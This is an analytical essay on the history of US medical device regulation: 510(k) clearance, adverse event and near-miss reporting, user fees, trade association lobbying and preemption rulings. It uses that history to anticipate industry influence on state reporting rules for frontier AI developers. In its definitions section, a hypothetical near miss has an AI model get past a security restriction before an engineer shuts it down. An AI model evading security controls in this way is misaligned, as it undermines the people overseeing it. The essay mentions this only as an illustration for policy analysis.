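# What medical device industry influence on postmarket rules predicts for AI oversight

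## How medical devices are regulated in the United States, and who speaks for their makers

In US law, a medical device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article that people use to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and that does not work mainly through chemical action in the body. That last condition separates devices from drugs. Devices range from tongue depressors and bandages to pacemakers and heart-lung machines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that also oversees drugs, regulates devices through its Center for Devices and Radiological Health. The center reviews some devices before sale and collects reports of failures afterwards.

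Most US medical device regulation goes back to the Medical Device Amendments, which Congress passed in 1976. Device makers' trade associations have helped shape the rules ever since. In 2025, US states began to write reporting rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models, and those companies are now lobbying over the details. Fifty years of device regulation are therefore useful evidence of what industries tend to ask for in such rules and how much of it they get.

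### Three risk classes and two routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by the risk they pose to patients. Class I is low risk and includes elastic bandages and examination gloves. Class II is moderate risk and includes powered wheelchairs and infusion pumps. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as heart valves and silicone gel-filled breast implants. According to the Congressional Research Service, all three classes must meet minimum requirements called general controls, which include registering with the FDA and listing the product. Many Class I products, such as ice bags, need nothing more, and a company can start selling them as soon as it has registered.

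A company with a riskier product usually needs the FDA's permission first, and there are two main ways to get it.

The maker of a new heart valve has to apply for premarket approval, which means running clinical studies and submitting evidence that gives the FDA reasonable assurance that the valve itself is safe and effective.

A new powered wheelchair can take the other route, 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer chooses an older wheelchair already on the market, called the predicate, and compares the new one to it. If the new chair has the same use and is similar enough in technology and performance, the FDA finds it substantially equivalent and clears it. The agency can reject the predicate, but it does not usually ask for clinical data. This route is much cheaper and faster than premarket approval, but a clearance is only as informative as what is known about the predicate, a weakness researchers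 have since studied in detail.

Far more devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance than through premarket approval. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2009 count by Congress's audit office of more than 50,000 devices that manufacturers had listed over five years. About 67 percent were exempt from review, 31 percent had come through 510(k) clearance and 1 percent through premarket approval. In the mid-2010s, the FDA still received more than 4,000 510(k) submissions a year, compared with about 40 original applications for premarket approval.

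The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review that the FDA requested, gives several reasons why devices are not all tested the way drugs are. Manufacturers revise a device repeatedly over a short product life, whereas any change to a drug's molecule in effect creates a new drug. Many devices serve too few patients for a large randomized trial. Device technology also changes so quickly that a long study before sale, which might catch a slow-developing risk, is often impractical. These reasons gave Congress grounds to regulate devices more lightly than drugs regardless of lobbying by trade associations, which makes it harder to infer industry influence from lenient rules.

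The same committee also concluded that oversight after sale has to work, because no review before sale can be perfect. Recent recall data support this even for the devices that get the toughest review. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, summarizes research in the medical journal JAMA on high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA had approved over the previous decade. More than a third had serious recalls. The recalled devices shared no consistent characteristics, so it is hard to see how reviewers could have identified them in advance.

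### Reports, recalls and fees

Postmarket surveillance is everything done to learn how a product performs after it goes on sale, and it starts with a duty to report. The FDA first issued the reporting regulation in 1984, and Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005).

A manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* normally gives the company 30 calendar days from becoming aware of the event. The company has five work days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has designated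 that type of event for faster reporting.

The second part of the duty covers near misses. Suppose an infusion pump stops halfway through a dose, but a nurse notices immediately and the patient is fine. The manufacturer still has to report the failure if another like it would be likely to injure someone. The rule is meant to let the regulator learn about a defect before it injures anyone.

Only the manufacturer is required to tell the FDA about a near miss. The manufacturer also evaluates each complaint and decides, at least at first, whether a repeat of the malfunction would be likely to hurt someone. A hospital must report a death that it suspects a device caused to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, in each case within ten work days. It does not have to report malfunctions. An importer must report malfunctions, but only to the manufacturer. Hospitals,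 doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

Most of these adverse event reports end up in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports on devices. The agency receives over two million device reports a year, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. That total doesn't measure how dangerous devices are. A report does not establish that the device caused the event, many events go unreported, and the FDA can't calculate a rate because it lacks information on how often people use each device. MAUDE can show clusters of similar failures that somebody should investigate, but this depends on companies filing properly. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, reported on a study that put the undercount at 12,000 events or more, after the FDA had let some companies submit late or incomplete information.

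The FDA is replacing the MAUDE database. In March 2026 it launched a single platform for adverse event reports on all the products it regulates, and it planned to move device reports there by the end of May. But The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-August, still drew on MAUDE and described it as updated monthly. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) advised companies that the new platform makes reports easier for outsiders to search but doesn't change the duty to report.

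The usual remedy for a defective device is a recall, though a recalled device often stays where it is. In October 2026, for instance, ICU Medical corrected its intravenous tubing sets by updating the instructions for use, while in November Tandem Diabetes removed insulin pumps. Both recalls appear in *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA device center's running list of news. Companies normally recall devices voluntarily. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains that the FDA can order a recall if a manufacturer or importer fails to act on a defective or dangerous product.

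Device makers pay user fees that fund part of the FDA's work. Congress first authorized these fees in 2002 and renews them every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate an agreement in which the FDA commits to performance goals, many of them about how fast it reviews applications. According to the Congressional Research Service, fees supplied $127 million of the device center's $450 million budget in fiscal year 2016. The center could generally spend that money only on reviewing devices before sale. Such an agreement gives the FDA more staff to review applications but does little for the people who read adverse event reports. This imbalance comes from the statute and would exist even if every company negotiated in good faith.

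The latest agreement, which the FDA and industry presented in August 2026, would bring in about $580 million a year. Congress has to pass it before the current program expires on September 30, 2027 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*).

### The trade associations

Two associations led the industry side of that negotiation. The larger is the Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed), which appears in documents from the early decades of device regulation under its former name, the Health Industry Manufacturers Association (HIMA). The other, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), speaks mainly for smaller and entrepreneurial companies.

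AdvaMed had 645 member companies in January 2026, up from 341 nine years earlier, and its revenue rose from $36 million to $57 million, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Members range from startups to multinationals and include makers of diagnostic tests, scanners and health software.

Only a small part of that revenue goes to reported lobbying. AdvaMed reported $860,000 of in-house lobbying for the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a website that follows Congress. At that rate it would spend about $3.4 million a year, or 6 percent of its revenue. AdvaMed's filings since 2003 total more than $83 million, according to Legis1. It has sometimes spent at a higher rate. Citeline's *AdvaMed Doubled Its Lobbying Spending Over Past Year* gives $5.6 million for 2019 and $2.1 million for the first three months of 2020. The available figure for MDMA also includes spending by AdvaMed and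 NEMA, an association of electrical manufacturers. The three groups together spent about $4.9 million in the first half of 2019, according to Medtech Insight's *Medtech Industry Groups Spend Millions In 2019 Lobbying For Device-Tax Repeal*. AdvaMed's political action committee spent far less, about $150,000 in the whole 2024 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Advanced Medical Technology Association Political Action Committee*.

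The associations act through several channels, and some of them leave a better paper trail than others.

AdvaMed's channels of influence include testimony, written comments on draft rules, and fee negotiations. CalMatters' *Advanced Medical Technology Association* records that its lobbyists testified on two California bills about automated decision-making, AB 2930 in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025. Agencies usually publish the written comments they receive. The fee negotiations are unusual, since few industries meet with their regulator every five years to agree on its funding and targets. AdvaMed sent three experts to the FDA's opening public meeting in August 2025, and nine more meetings followed before the end of the year.

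The associations also draft legislation. AdvaMed counts among its successes a Utah law that protects companies from lawsuits over ethylene oxide, a gas they use to sterilize devices. Plaintiffs there must now meet strict standards of evidence, including proof of willful misconduct, and AdvaMed plans to seek similar laws in other states. When these efforts fail, AdvaMed goes to court. It has sued the Library of Congress over a copyright exemption that lets independent repairers get around software locks on medical equipment.

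The industry does not always want a weaker FDA. When the Trump administration laid off staff at the agency's device center in 2025, AdvaMed worried that reviews would slow down. It campaigned to have the staff rehired and claims credit for the reversal. Companies that need permission to sell their devices have good reason to want enough reviewers, but this is little evidence of how they feel about the staff who investigate malfunctions.

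### How to tell whether lobbying changed a rule

Lobbying totals are the easiest evidence to find but among the least informative. Spending peaked around 2019, when the industry was fighting a 2.3 percent tax on device sales, which Congress repealed at the end of that year. Someone looking only at the totals could easily mistake the peak for a campaign against safety rules.

The disclosure forms don't settle the matter, because they list topics without positions. MDMA's *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed that January, lists "Issues related to" the Medical Device Recall Improvement Act but doesn't show whether MDMA wanted the bill passed, amended or defeated. AdvaMed's *Lobbying Report* (2026) also gives no position on the user fee renewal, which it lists alongside tariffs, Medicare coverage and the tax treatment of research spending, and it doesn't show how much effort went into each.

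The associations' own claims of success are specific, but they are written for members, and an association funded partly by dues has a strong incentive to claim credit. AdvaMed's *Membership has its Privileges* (2026) even attaches dollar values to legislation, such as $2.3 million to $6.8 million a year for a provision that requires the FDA to account for how it uses device fees.

A stricter test counts only traced influence, meaning a rule change for which someone can produce both a written request from industry and the matching legal text or agreement. AdvaMed's account of a Georgia privacy bill illustrates the evidence needed. According to AdvaMed, the original bill lacked two exemptions from the association's model language, and a new version with all of its exclusions appeared a month after it met state senator John Albers in January 2025. Anyone can check this account by comparing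 the model language with the new bill, but a match would show influence only on a bill, which is not yet a rule.

It is harder to tell how much the industry influenced the 2026 user fee agreement. At the start of the talks, AdvaMed said that the program needed no major changes, and the agreement contains no major new initiatives. But AdvaMed had also called for further cuts in review times, and the review goals stay mostly as they were. Barbara Marsden, an FDA official, said this was because the agency already met most goals at least 90 percent of the time and could not realistically go higher. So the industry got the part of its request that the FDA had its own reasons to grant. Tracing influence can show that an industry asked for something and that it happened, but not whether it would have happened anyway. Answering that requires looking at the agency's budget, the statute and what the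 regulator wanted.

### The AI terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The state laws that now cover these companies identify them by the computing power they use in training and sometimes also by revenue. Developers and outside testers run model evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, and how it behaves when it has the chance to break its instructions. Evaluations before release serve roughly the same purpose as premarket review of devices. An AI incident is an event in which a model causes harm or could have done so. If a model gets past a security restriction and an engineer shuts it down before it does any damage, that is a near miss, like the pump that stopped while the nurse was watching.

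## 1976 to 2008: How clearance and reporting rules were written and trimmed

### The Medical Device Amendments of 1976

Before 1976, a company could sell a new pacemaker in the United States without first showing it to the FDA. The agency could seize mislabeled or adulterated devices only after they went on sale, and it had to prove its case in court. This worked fairly well against quack cures but was little use against devices that helped most patients and injured some, where the aim was to make the product safer rather than remove it.

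*Managing the Medical Arms Race* (Foote, 1992), a history of government policy toward the device industry, describes how pressure for a stronger law grew. In 1970 Theodore Cooper, who directed the federal Heart and Lung Institute, surveyed the previous ten years and found 10,000 injuries from medical devices, including 731 deaths, 512 of them caused by defective heart valves. In 1971 A. H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, which injured thousands of women. Members of Congress introduced bills to expand the FDA's powers every year from 1969 to 1975.

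Device makers were poorly placed to resist the law. Many were small firms with no political experience, and Foote calls the industry of the time "reactive, not proactive." HIMA, AdvaMed's predecessor, was active by July 1975, when Wolfe and Johnson criticized its proposals before a House subcommittee in *Medical Device Legislation* (1975), but Foote dates its founding to 1976, too late to stop the law.

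Wolfe and Johnson, of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought the House bill gave manufacturers a part in every decision. Under the bill, the FDA would control many devices through performance standards, written requirements for how a type of device must perform. The FDA could write a standard itself only if no suitable outside group offered to. Wolfe and Johnson counted seven opportunities for manufacturers to object and delay, three of them in court. They predicted that the FDA would rarely or never get good standards this way, and they wanted testing before sale instead. HIMA's guidelines asked that standards reflect a consensus and leave out mandatory test methods unless they were absolutely necessary.

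They were right about the standards. According to Foote, the FDA had not issued any by 1988, although more than half of the 1,700 types of device were in the class that was supposed to have them.

HIMA did not necessarily design the procedure. Foote attributes the law's complexity to the variety of devices and to Congress's distrust of the FDA, which led lawmakers to write detailed instructions to force the agency to regulate vigorously. The Institute of Medicine points out that the amendments more than doubled the length of the existing food and drug act. Standards were also hard to write. In 1975 one FDA advisory panel estimated that it would take 15 years to develop them for the anesthesia devices on its list. HIMA's guidelines are a written request, but they concerned the content of standards that the FDA never issued. There is no legal text to compare them with, so this is not traced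 influence.

### How a notification clause became the main route to market

In 1976 thousands of devices were already on sale, and the FDA had reviewed very few of them. Congress let them stay on the market, a practice called grandfathering, and told the FDA to sort every existing type into one of the three risk classes. Makers of the riskiest types would eventually have to apply for premarket approval. Any new type of device would start in Class III.

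Under that plan, the maker of a near copy of an old syringe would have needed full approval, while the maker of the old syringe carried on selling. Congress therefore allowed a new device into the same class, under the same rules, as a device sold before the amendments if the two were substantially equivalent. Section 510(k) required the company to notify the FDA 90 days before it started selling the new device.

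Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, argues that Congress expected this clause to play a small and temporary role, and that it became dominant because almost everything around it failed. The FDA took 14 years to classify the existing devices, and it did not require an approval application for any grandfathered high-risk device until June 1984. Shapiro defends 510(k) clearance and is a lawyer at a firm with an FDA practice, so he has reasons to prefer an account in which nobody captured the agency, but these dates support his argument.

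Congress had also left "substantially equivalent" undefined, and the FDA did not publish a working definition until 1986. A House committee did write in 1976 that differences in materials, design or energy source would bear on safety, and that devices with such differences should go into Class III.

The FDA did not always follow the House committee's guidance, and it was more lenient with pacemaker leads, the wires that connect a pacemaker to the heart muscle. Medtronic, the largest pacemaker company, made major changes to its polyurethane leads, and the FDA treated the new versions as substantially equivalent because they did the same job as the old ones. Certain models reportedly failed at a rate of 10 percent or more by the third year after implantation. Congress held hearings in 1984, and by the mid-1980s the FDA was asking for much more test data on devices of this kind.

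About twenty years after the amendments, companies were filing roughly 5,000 notifications a year, and the FDA found 98 percent of the devices substantially equivalent, according to *FDA Regulatory Programs*, an article in MDDI, a trade magazine for device makers. A high pass rate is partly to be expected, because the applicant chooses the device used for comparison. Manufacturers gained enormously from the 510(k) route, but neither Foote nor Shapiro describes an industry request behind its growth. The statute's design and the FDA's own decisions are enough to explain that growth.

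### The 1984 reporting rule and the reports that never arrived

The 1976 amendments let the FDA demand reports of device failures, but the agency first had to write a rule. Until it did, a manufacturer had no duty to tell the FDA that its device had killed someone, as Congress's audit office, GAO (1983), pointed out. (GAO is now the Government Accountability Office and was then the General Accounting Office.)

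The FDA proposed a reporting rule in 1980, revised the proposal in 1983 and issued the final rule in September 1984. Manufacturers complained that the broad definitions and short deadlines would make them report too much. The final rule still contained the core of today's reporting duty, including the requirement to report near misses, so the manufacturers lost on substance. They may have gained some time, but a change of president and a new White House review of regulatory costs also fell within those four years, so it is hard to say how much of the delay they caused.

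GAO then measured how many device problems the FDA had not heard about. For *Medical Devices* (1986), GAO auditors sent questionnaires to a nationally representative sample of 2,038 community hospitals, and 1,651 replied. The questions covered ten types of device, including heart valves, infusion pumps and anesthesia machines, which the auditors and a panel of experts chose as likely to cause problems. Hospital staff described their most significant problem with a device in 1984 and named any outside organization they had told. The auditors asked that organization whether it had received the report and whom it had told, and followed the report until it reached the FDA or went no further.

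Eleanor Chelimsky, who led the GAO division responsible, presented the results to Congress. Projected to all such hospitals, the survey's findings came to 1,175 problems. According to *Medical Devices* (Chelimsky, 1987), about 9 percent had injured a patient and another 37 percent could have caused serious injury or death. Hospitals had told someone outside the hospital about 51 percent of the problems, nearly always orally. Manufacturers had only 12 percent of the incidents in their central files, and less than 1 percent were in the FDA's files. Hospitals were less likely to report a problem if it had injured someone, and they did not report the one death in the survey. More than half of the staff did not know that they could report to the FDA.

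The auditors picked trouble-prone devices and asked for only one problem per hospital, so their figure is not an estimate for devices in general. It also describes 1984, before the new rule took effect. But the study does show where information got lost. About half of it never left the hospital. Lobbying is a poor explanation for hospital staff not passing on problems, and the 1984 rule didn't apply to hospitals. Some of the rest stopped at manufacturers' regional offices or with independent distributors, which had no duty to report either.

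GAO recommended requiring distributors to report. It also suggested that the FDA look into a voluntary system in which a representative group of hospitals would report to manufacturers. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, first wanted to see how the new rule worked.

Reporting worked badly at first. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report had done so in any given year since 1985, and the agency's system could not handle the reports it did get. Foote cites another GAO finding, that only about half of all recalls had an associated report. The FDA usually learned of the defect in some other way.

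### The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990

On the same day in November, GAO gave Congress a second statement, also titled *Medical Devices* (1989), about review before sale. GAO found that the FDA was clearing most devices without direct evidence that they were safe and effective, and that the law needed a definition of substantial equivalence.

Congress defined substantial equivalence in the *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990*, as GAO had requested. A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and it qualifies if its technological characteristics are also the same. If the materials, design or energy source have changed significantly, the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as one legally on the market and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. A pacemaker lead made of a new plastic, for example, would have to meet this second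 test. The FDA can demand clinical data if it needs them to decide. Shapiro notes that Congress took the definition from the FDA's own practice.

The Act also changed which devices could serve as predicates. Until 1990, a company comparing its product to a recent model had to show a chain of clearances leading back to a device sold before the amendments. Afterwards it could cite the recent model directly, unless that model had come through premarket approval. Shapiro defends the change because it meant the comparison was no longer tied to the technology of 1976.

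Small differences can add up. If each of five successive infusion pumps closely resembles the one before, the fifth may still have little in common with the first. The first may also never have had a safety review. The Institute of Medicine found that when the FDA classified the older devices, it looked at the risks of each type and did not assess individual products. Researchers later linked particular injuries to such chains of devices. There is no written industry request for this part of the Act, although companies plainly benefited from it.

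The rest of the 1990 Act was mostly bad news for manufacturers, because it added duties after sale:

- Hospitals took on the duty to report deaths and serious injuries that they still have. Twice a year they also had to send the FDA a summary.
- Distributors had to report deaths and serious injuries to both the FDA and the manufacturer. Their duty took effect in May 1992, according to the Federal Register (2005).
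- Makers of permanent implants, and of life-supporting devices used outside hospitals, had to keep track of where each one went if its failure could seriously harm a patient. In a recall they could then find the people who had it.
- Makers of certain implants and other high-risk devices first sold after January 1, 1991 had to carry out surveillance studies.

Congress also adopted a GAO recommendation that each manufacturer certify every year how many reports it had filed, or that it had filed none. A long dispute over the wording followed. The FDA's draft rule of November 1991 also required manufacturers to certify that they had filed every report they owed. Manufacturers objected that the statute did not include this requirement.

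Public Citizen's *Medical Device Incident Reporting* (1993) explains why the wording mattered. A company that learned of 1,000 reportable events but filed only 500 reports could truthfully certify that it had filed 500. Under the FDA's wording, that certification would be false, exposing the company to fines or its managers to prison. At the time, no company had ever received a final civil or criminal penalty for breaking the reporting rules, so false certification, a second offense that was easier to prove, would have been a real threat.

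A few years later, HIMA fought another part of the reporting system. In December 1995 the FDA issued a final rule that required baseline reports, in which a manufacturer would give basic information about a device when it first reported an event involving it. HIMA's written comments opposed the requirement categorically and proposed a trial with about ten devices as a fallback, according to The Gray Sheet's *MDR baseline reporting should be implemented on pilot basis, if at all*. The FDA abolished baseline reports in 2008, saying that individual event reports already contained most of the same information. The change matched HIMA's request, but it came twelve years later and had a sensible administrative reason, so the request probably explains little of it.

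GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that manufacturers sent the FDA almost four times as many reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the previous four years. But the FDA had no systematic way of making sure anyone dealt with the problems they described, so the reports still gave no early warning.

### What the industry asked for in 1995 and got in 1997

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994. On October 12, 1995, three industry groups sent draft legislation to leading members of Congress: HIMA, the electrical manufacturers' association NEMA, and the National Medical Device Coalition, whose members included MDMA. MDDI (1995) described the draft's main provisions. Congress passed the *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* two years later, so this is a rare case in which a detailed written request can be compared with a statute.

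| Industry's draft bill, 1995 | The 1997 Act |
|---|---|
| Exempt Class I devices from 510(k) | Exempts them, unless they are important for preventing harm to health or could pose an unreasonable risk |
| Create a way to exempt Class II devices without reclassifying them | The FDA must list exempt Class II types, and companies can petition to add others |
| Decide on each 510(k) within 90 days or explain the delay in writing (HIMA and NEMA) | The FDA must decide within 90 days |
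| Let a company start selling if the FDA has not objected within 90 days (the coalition) | No such provision: the company still has to wait for the FDA's order |
| Stop the FDA from delaying a clearance because a company breaks manufacturing rules | The same, unless the violation could pose a serious risk to health |
| Make the FDA recognize national and international standards | Lets the FDA recognize them |
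| Allow accredited outside reviewers for 510(k) notices, premarket approval and factory inspections | Allows them for 510(k) notices, but not for the riskier devices |

On the exemptions, the 90-day deadline and the manufacturing rules, the law matches the industry's requests closely enough to count as traced influence. It's still not certain that Congress acted because the industry asked. The FDA had a backlog of 510(k) notices and streamlined the process on its own in 1996, as Shapiro recounts, and an agency short of reviewers has little reason to use their time on low-risk devices such as bandages.

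Congress granted only part of the industry's request for third-party review. Under the 1997 Act, a manufacturer can choose and directly pay an accredited private organization to review its 510(k) notice. The organization sends a recommendation to the FDA, which has 30 days to make the final decision. The risk is that reviewers will go easy on the manufacturers that pay them. Congress barred reviewers that a manufacturer owns or controls. It also excluded all Class III devices, along with Class II devices that are permanent implants, support life or need clinical data. The industry had also wanted private review of premarket approval applications, but Congress did not allow it. In 2002, Congress authorized private factory inspections, which the industry had also requested in 1995.

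MDDI's account of the draft does not mention the least burdensome rule, which many in the industry considered the most important part of the 1997 Act. The rule has two provisions. When the FDA specifies the clinical data it needs to approve a device, it must consider the least burdensome appropriate way to evaluate whether the device works. When a new device differs in technology from its predicate, the FDA may ask only for information necessary to decide whether the two are equivalent, and must again consider the least burdensome way to show equivalence. The legal standards for approval and clearance stayed the same, but when an FDA reviewer wants one more study, the company can now ask why the decision requires it.

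Clinica's *FDA readies to implement "least burdensome" provision*, a trade press report from about four years after the Act, reports that the industry thought highly of the rule. The FDA published its final guidance on its page about the two provisions in September 2002, almost five years after Congress acted. Industry influence is a plausible explanation for the rule, but the evidence of industry enthusiasm dates from after the law passed. Tracing the influence would require a written request from before then.

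The 1997 Act also narrowed 510(k) review by requiring the FDA to judge a device's intended use from the manufacturer's proposed label. If reviewers suspected that doctors would mainly use a device for something else, they could in some cases demand a warning on the label, but they could not treat the other use as the intended one.

Congress also loosened the rules on what happens after sale, according to Rowberg, Randall and colleagues' section-by-section comparison of the old and new law in *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (1998). The 1990 Act had required surveillance studies for certain devices. From 1997 the FDA could decide whether to order them, normally for no more than 36 months. Manufacturers also no longer had to track a device unless the FDA ordered them to.

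Reporting duties shrank too, and the FDA rewrote its regulations to match. Distributors no longer had to report anything, only keep records of complaints, although GAO had found in 1986 that reports got stuck with them. Hospitals had to send a summary once a year instead of twice. The annual certification that manufacturers had disputed since 1991 ended.

Congress told the FDA to plan a system in which only a representative group of hospitals would report. GAO had suggested a similar group in 1986, but as an addition to the existing duties, while Congress wanted it to replace reporting by all hospitals. That system was never adopted, so all hospitals must still report.

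It is unclear how much of this the industry obtained. MDDI's summary of the 1995 draft mentions neither surveillance nor reporting. The repeal of the certification is the change most nearly traceable to industry influence, because manufacturers had objected to it for years, but the objection that Public Citizen recorded was to the FDA's wording, not to certification itself. There was also a respectable argument for cutting paperwork, since GAO had just shown that the FDA was not dealing properly with the reports it already had.

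Some manufacturers wanted to go much further. At a meeting at HIMA's headquarters, they suggested that the FDA abolish device reporting if it could not show that the program protected public health, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA holding meetings with industry to gather input on reengineering program*. The core reporting duty remained, though in 1997 the FDA also began to let some manufacturers use summary reporting.

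### The 2002 user fee law

Reviews were still slower than companies wanted, and the FDA lacked the staff to speed them up. In the *Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act of 2002*, Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications. It set total fee revenue at about $25 million for 2003, rising to $35 million in 2007. According to *Implantable Devices* (Lind, 2017), a large company paid $234,495 for a premarket approval application in 2017 and a small one paid $58,624, though a small company's first application was free.

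The performance goals that the FDA accepts in return for the fees are in letters from the Secretary of Health and Human Services to House and Senate committees, not in the Act. According to the FDA's *Summary of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act of 2002*, the fees are "dedicated to meeting the goals" in those letters. The FDA pays no fine if it misses a goal, but it then has to ask the same companies to support the next renewal.

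Congress allowed the FDA to spend the fees on reviewing applications, inspecting a factory before approving its product, developing guidance and standards for reviews, and evaluating studies that the agency had made a condition of approval. The FDA could not use them to investigate a malfunction in a device cleared through 510(k). For surveillance after sale, Congress authorized separate taxpayer funding of $3 million for 2003 and $6 million for 2004, but it still had to provide the money in each year's budget.

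Congress had already limited fees to reviews when it introduced them for drugs in 1992, and it used the same model for devices, so the industry did not need to ask for this restriction. There is also a reasonable case for it, since a company that pays for a review can expect its money to go toward reviews. But the restriction still favored reviews, because the FDA's work on devices already on sale had to compete for money every year with everything else in the federal budget.

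The makeup of the negotiations reinforces this. FDA officials negotiate with trade associations, namely AdvaMed, MDMA and a few more specialized groups. Under later versions of the law, the FDA must also consult patient and consumer groups during the negotiations, but in separate meetings. The FDA then publishes the agreed package and sends it to Congress.

By then there is little time to change it. If Congress doesn't act before the old program expires, the fees stop and the FDA may have to lay off reviewers, which neither the agency nor the companies want. A lawmaker who wants a different bargain therefore risks being blamed for the layoffs. Lawmakers also like to attach other device provisions to the renewal, because it is one of the few device bills that has to pass.

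### Two Supreme Court cases on injury lawsuits

The 1976 amendments included a preemption clause, which bars states from imposing a requirement on a device that differs from, or adds to, a federal requirement about safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers later argued that this clause also blocked injury lawsuits. They reasoned that when a jury finds a device's design defective, it in effect requires a different design.

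Lora Lohr's Medtronic pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. The FDA had cleared the lead for market through its 510(k) process. When Lohr sued in Florida, Medtronic argued that federal law preempted her claims.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that 510(k) review is about equivalence, not safety. The FDA had compared the lead to older ones but had not required Medtronic to build it in any particular way, so there was no federal design requirement for a jury to contradict. Stevens also noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a premarket approval. All nine justices agreed that Lohr could sue over the design, and a five-to-four majority also allowed her claims about manufacturing and labeling.

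The next case concerned a device that had gone through premarket approval, the longer review. In 1996 a doctor opening Charles Riegel's coronary artery inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond the pressure stated on the label. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law preempted the main claims. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that premarket approval is a review of safety. Once a device is approved, the manufacturer has to make it almost exactly as the application describes, and a jury that demanded a safer design would contradict the FDA. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's own requirements.

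Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that Congress wrote the clause because some states, notably California, had started their own systems for approving devices before sale. Congress passed the amendments after the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women, many of whom were suing. Ginsburg found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to take the remedy of such lawsuits away from future patients without mentioning it.

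Medtronic asked for preemption in both cases but won it only in 2008. That ruling was a large gain for makers of approved devices, but it came from the court's interpretation of a 1976 clause, not from a new rule. The government had also changed its position, supporting Lohr in 1996 and Medtronic in 2008.

Since *Riegel*, patients with the riskiest devices have had the least access to the courts. A patient can sue over the bad design of a cleared infusion pump, and the manufacturer may have to hand over its internal documents, but a patient with a badly designed heart valve usually cannot sue because the FDA approved the design before sale. If the valve turns out to be dangerous, patients depend on the manufacturer's reports and on surveillance studies, which the FDA has not been required to order since 1997.

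## What studies found about clearance by substantial equivalence

In Lora Lohr's case, the Supreme Court treated 510(k) clearance as a finding that two devices are alike, not that either one is safe. Researchers have since studied how much this matters to patients. Some traced implants back through their predicates and found alarming results for metal hips and surgical mesh. Others counted recalls, and their results support the device makers more than critics usually admit.

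### How the FDA decides that two devices are equivalent

Suppose a company wants to sell a new infusion pump. It picks a predicate and compares the two pumps in its application. An FDA reviewer then works through five questions.

1. Is the predicate eligible? It can't be a device that came through premarket approval, or one that the FDA or a court has ordered off the market.
2. Does the new pump have the same intended use, judging by its proposed label? If not, the two are not equivalent.
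3. Is the technology the same? If so, the FDA clears the pump.
4. If the materials, design or energy source differ significantly, does the difference raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? A longer-lasting battery probably doesn't. Software that sets the dose by itself probably does, and the pump would then fail.
5. Does the company's information show that the pump is as safe and effective as the predicate? Laboratory tests are often enough, though the FDA can ask for clinical data.

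A pump that fails the substantial equivalence test is placed in Class III. The company can then apply for premarket approval or ask the FDA to move the pump to a lower class through de novo review. The Institute of Medicine found that nearly all devices with new technology pass as equivalent, so few companies need either option.

An FDA reviewer can't reject a predicate just because its maker has recalled it. Jeffrey Shuren, then the head of the FDA's device center, said in 2012 that the agency had to accept an eligible predicate unless it or a court had ordered the device off the market, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Past clearances also bind the FDA, so a bad device remains available as a predicate until somebody formally removes it. In 2011 the agency's data systems could not trace the history of its 510(k) decisions,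 according to the Institute of Medicine. A reviewer could compare a new device with its immediate predicate but had no systematic way to examine the earlier ones.

Laboratory tests and small studies miss small differences in safety between a new device and the old one, and these differences can add up over a long chain of comparisons. Suppose that 3 percent of the first pumps fail, and that each new version could fail 10 percent more often than the last without anyone noticing. After seven generations the failure rate could reach 5.8 percent, almost double, even though each decision looked reasonable. That is a worst case, since manufacturers also fix problems as they go. The same arithmetic would apply to anything judged mainly against its predecessor, including an AI model.

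If the first device in a chain was unsafe, an exact copy of it would be unsafe too, but the FDA would still have to find the two substantially equivalent.

### The DePuy hip

An artificial hip has a ball, called the head, that turns inside a cup fixed in the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip, both surfaces are metal and can shed particles into the surrounding tissue as they rub together. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, sold a metal-on-metal hip called the ASR.

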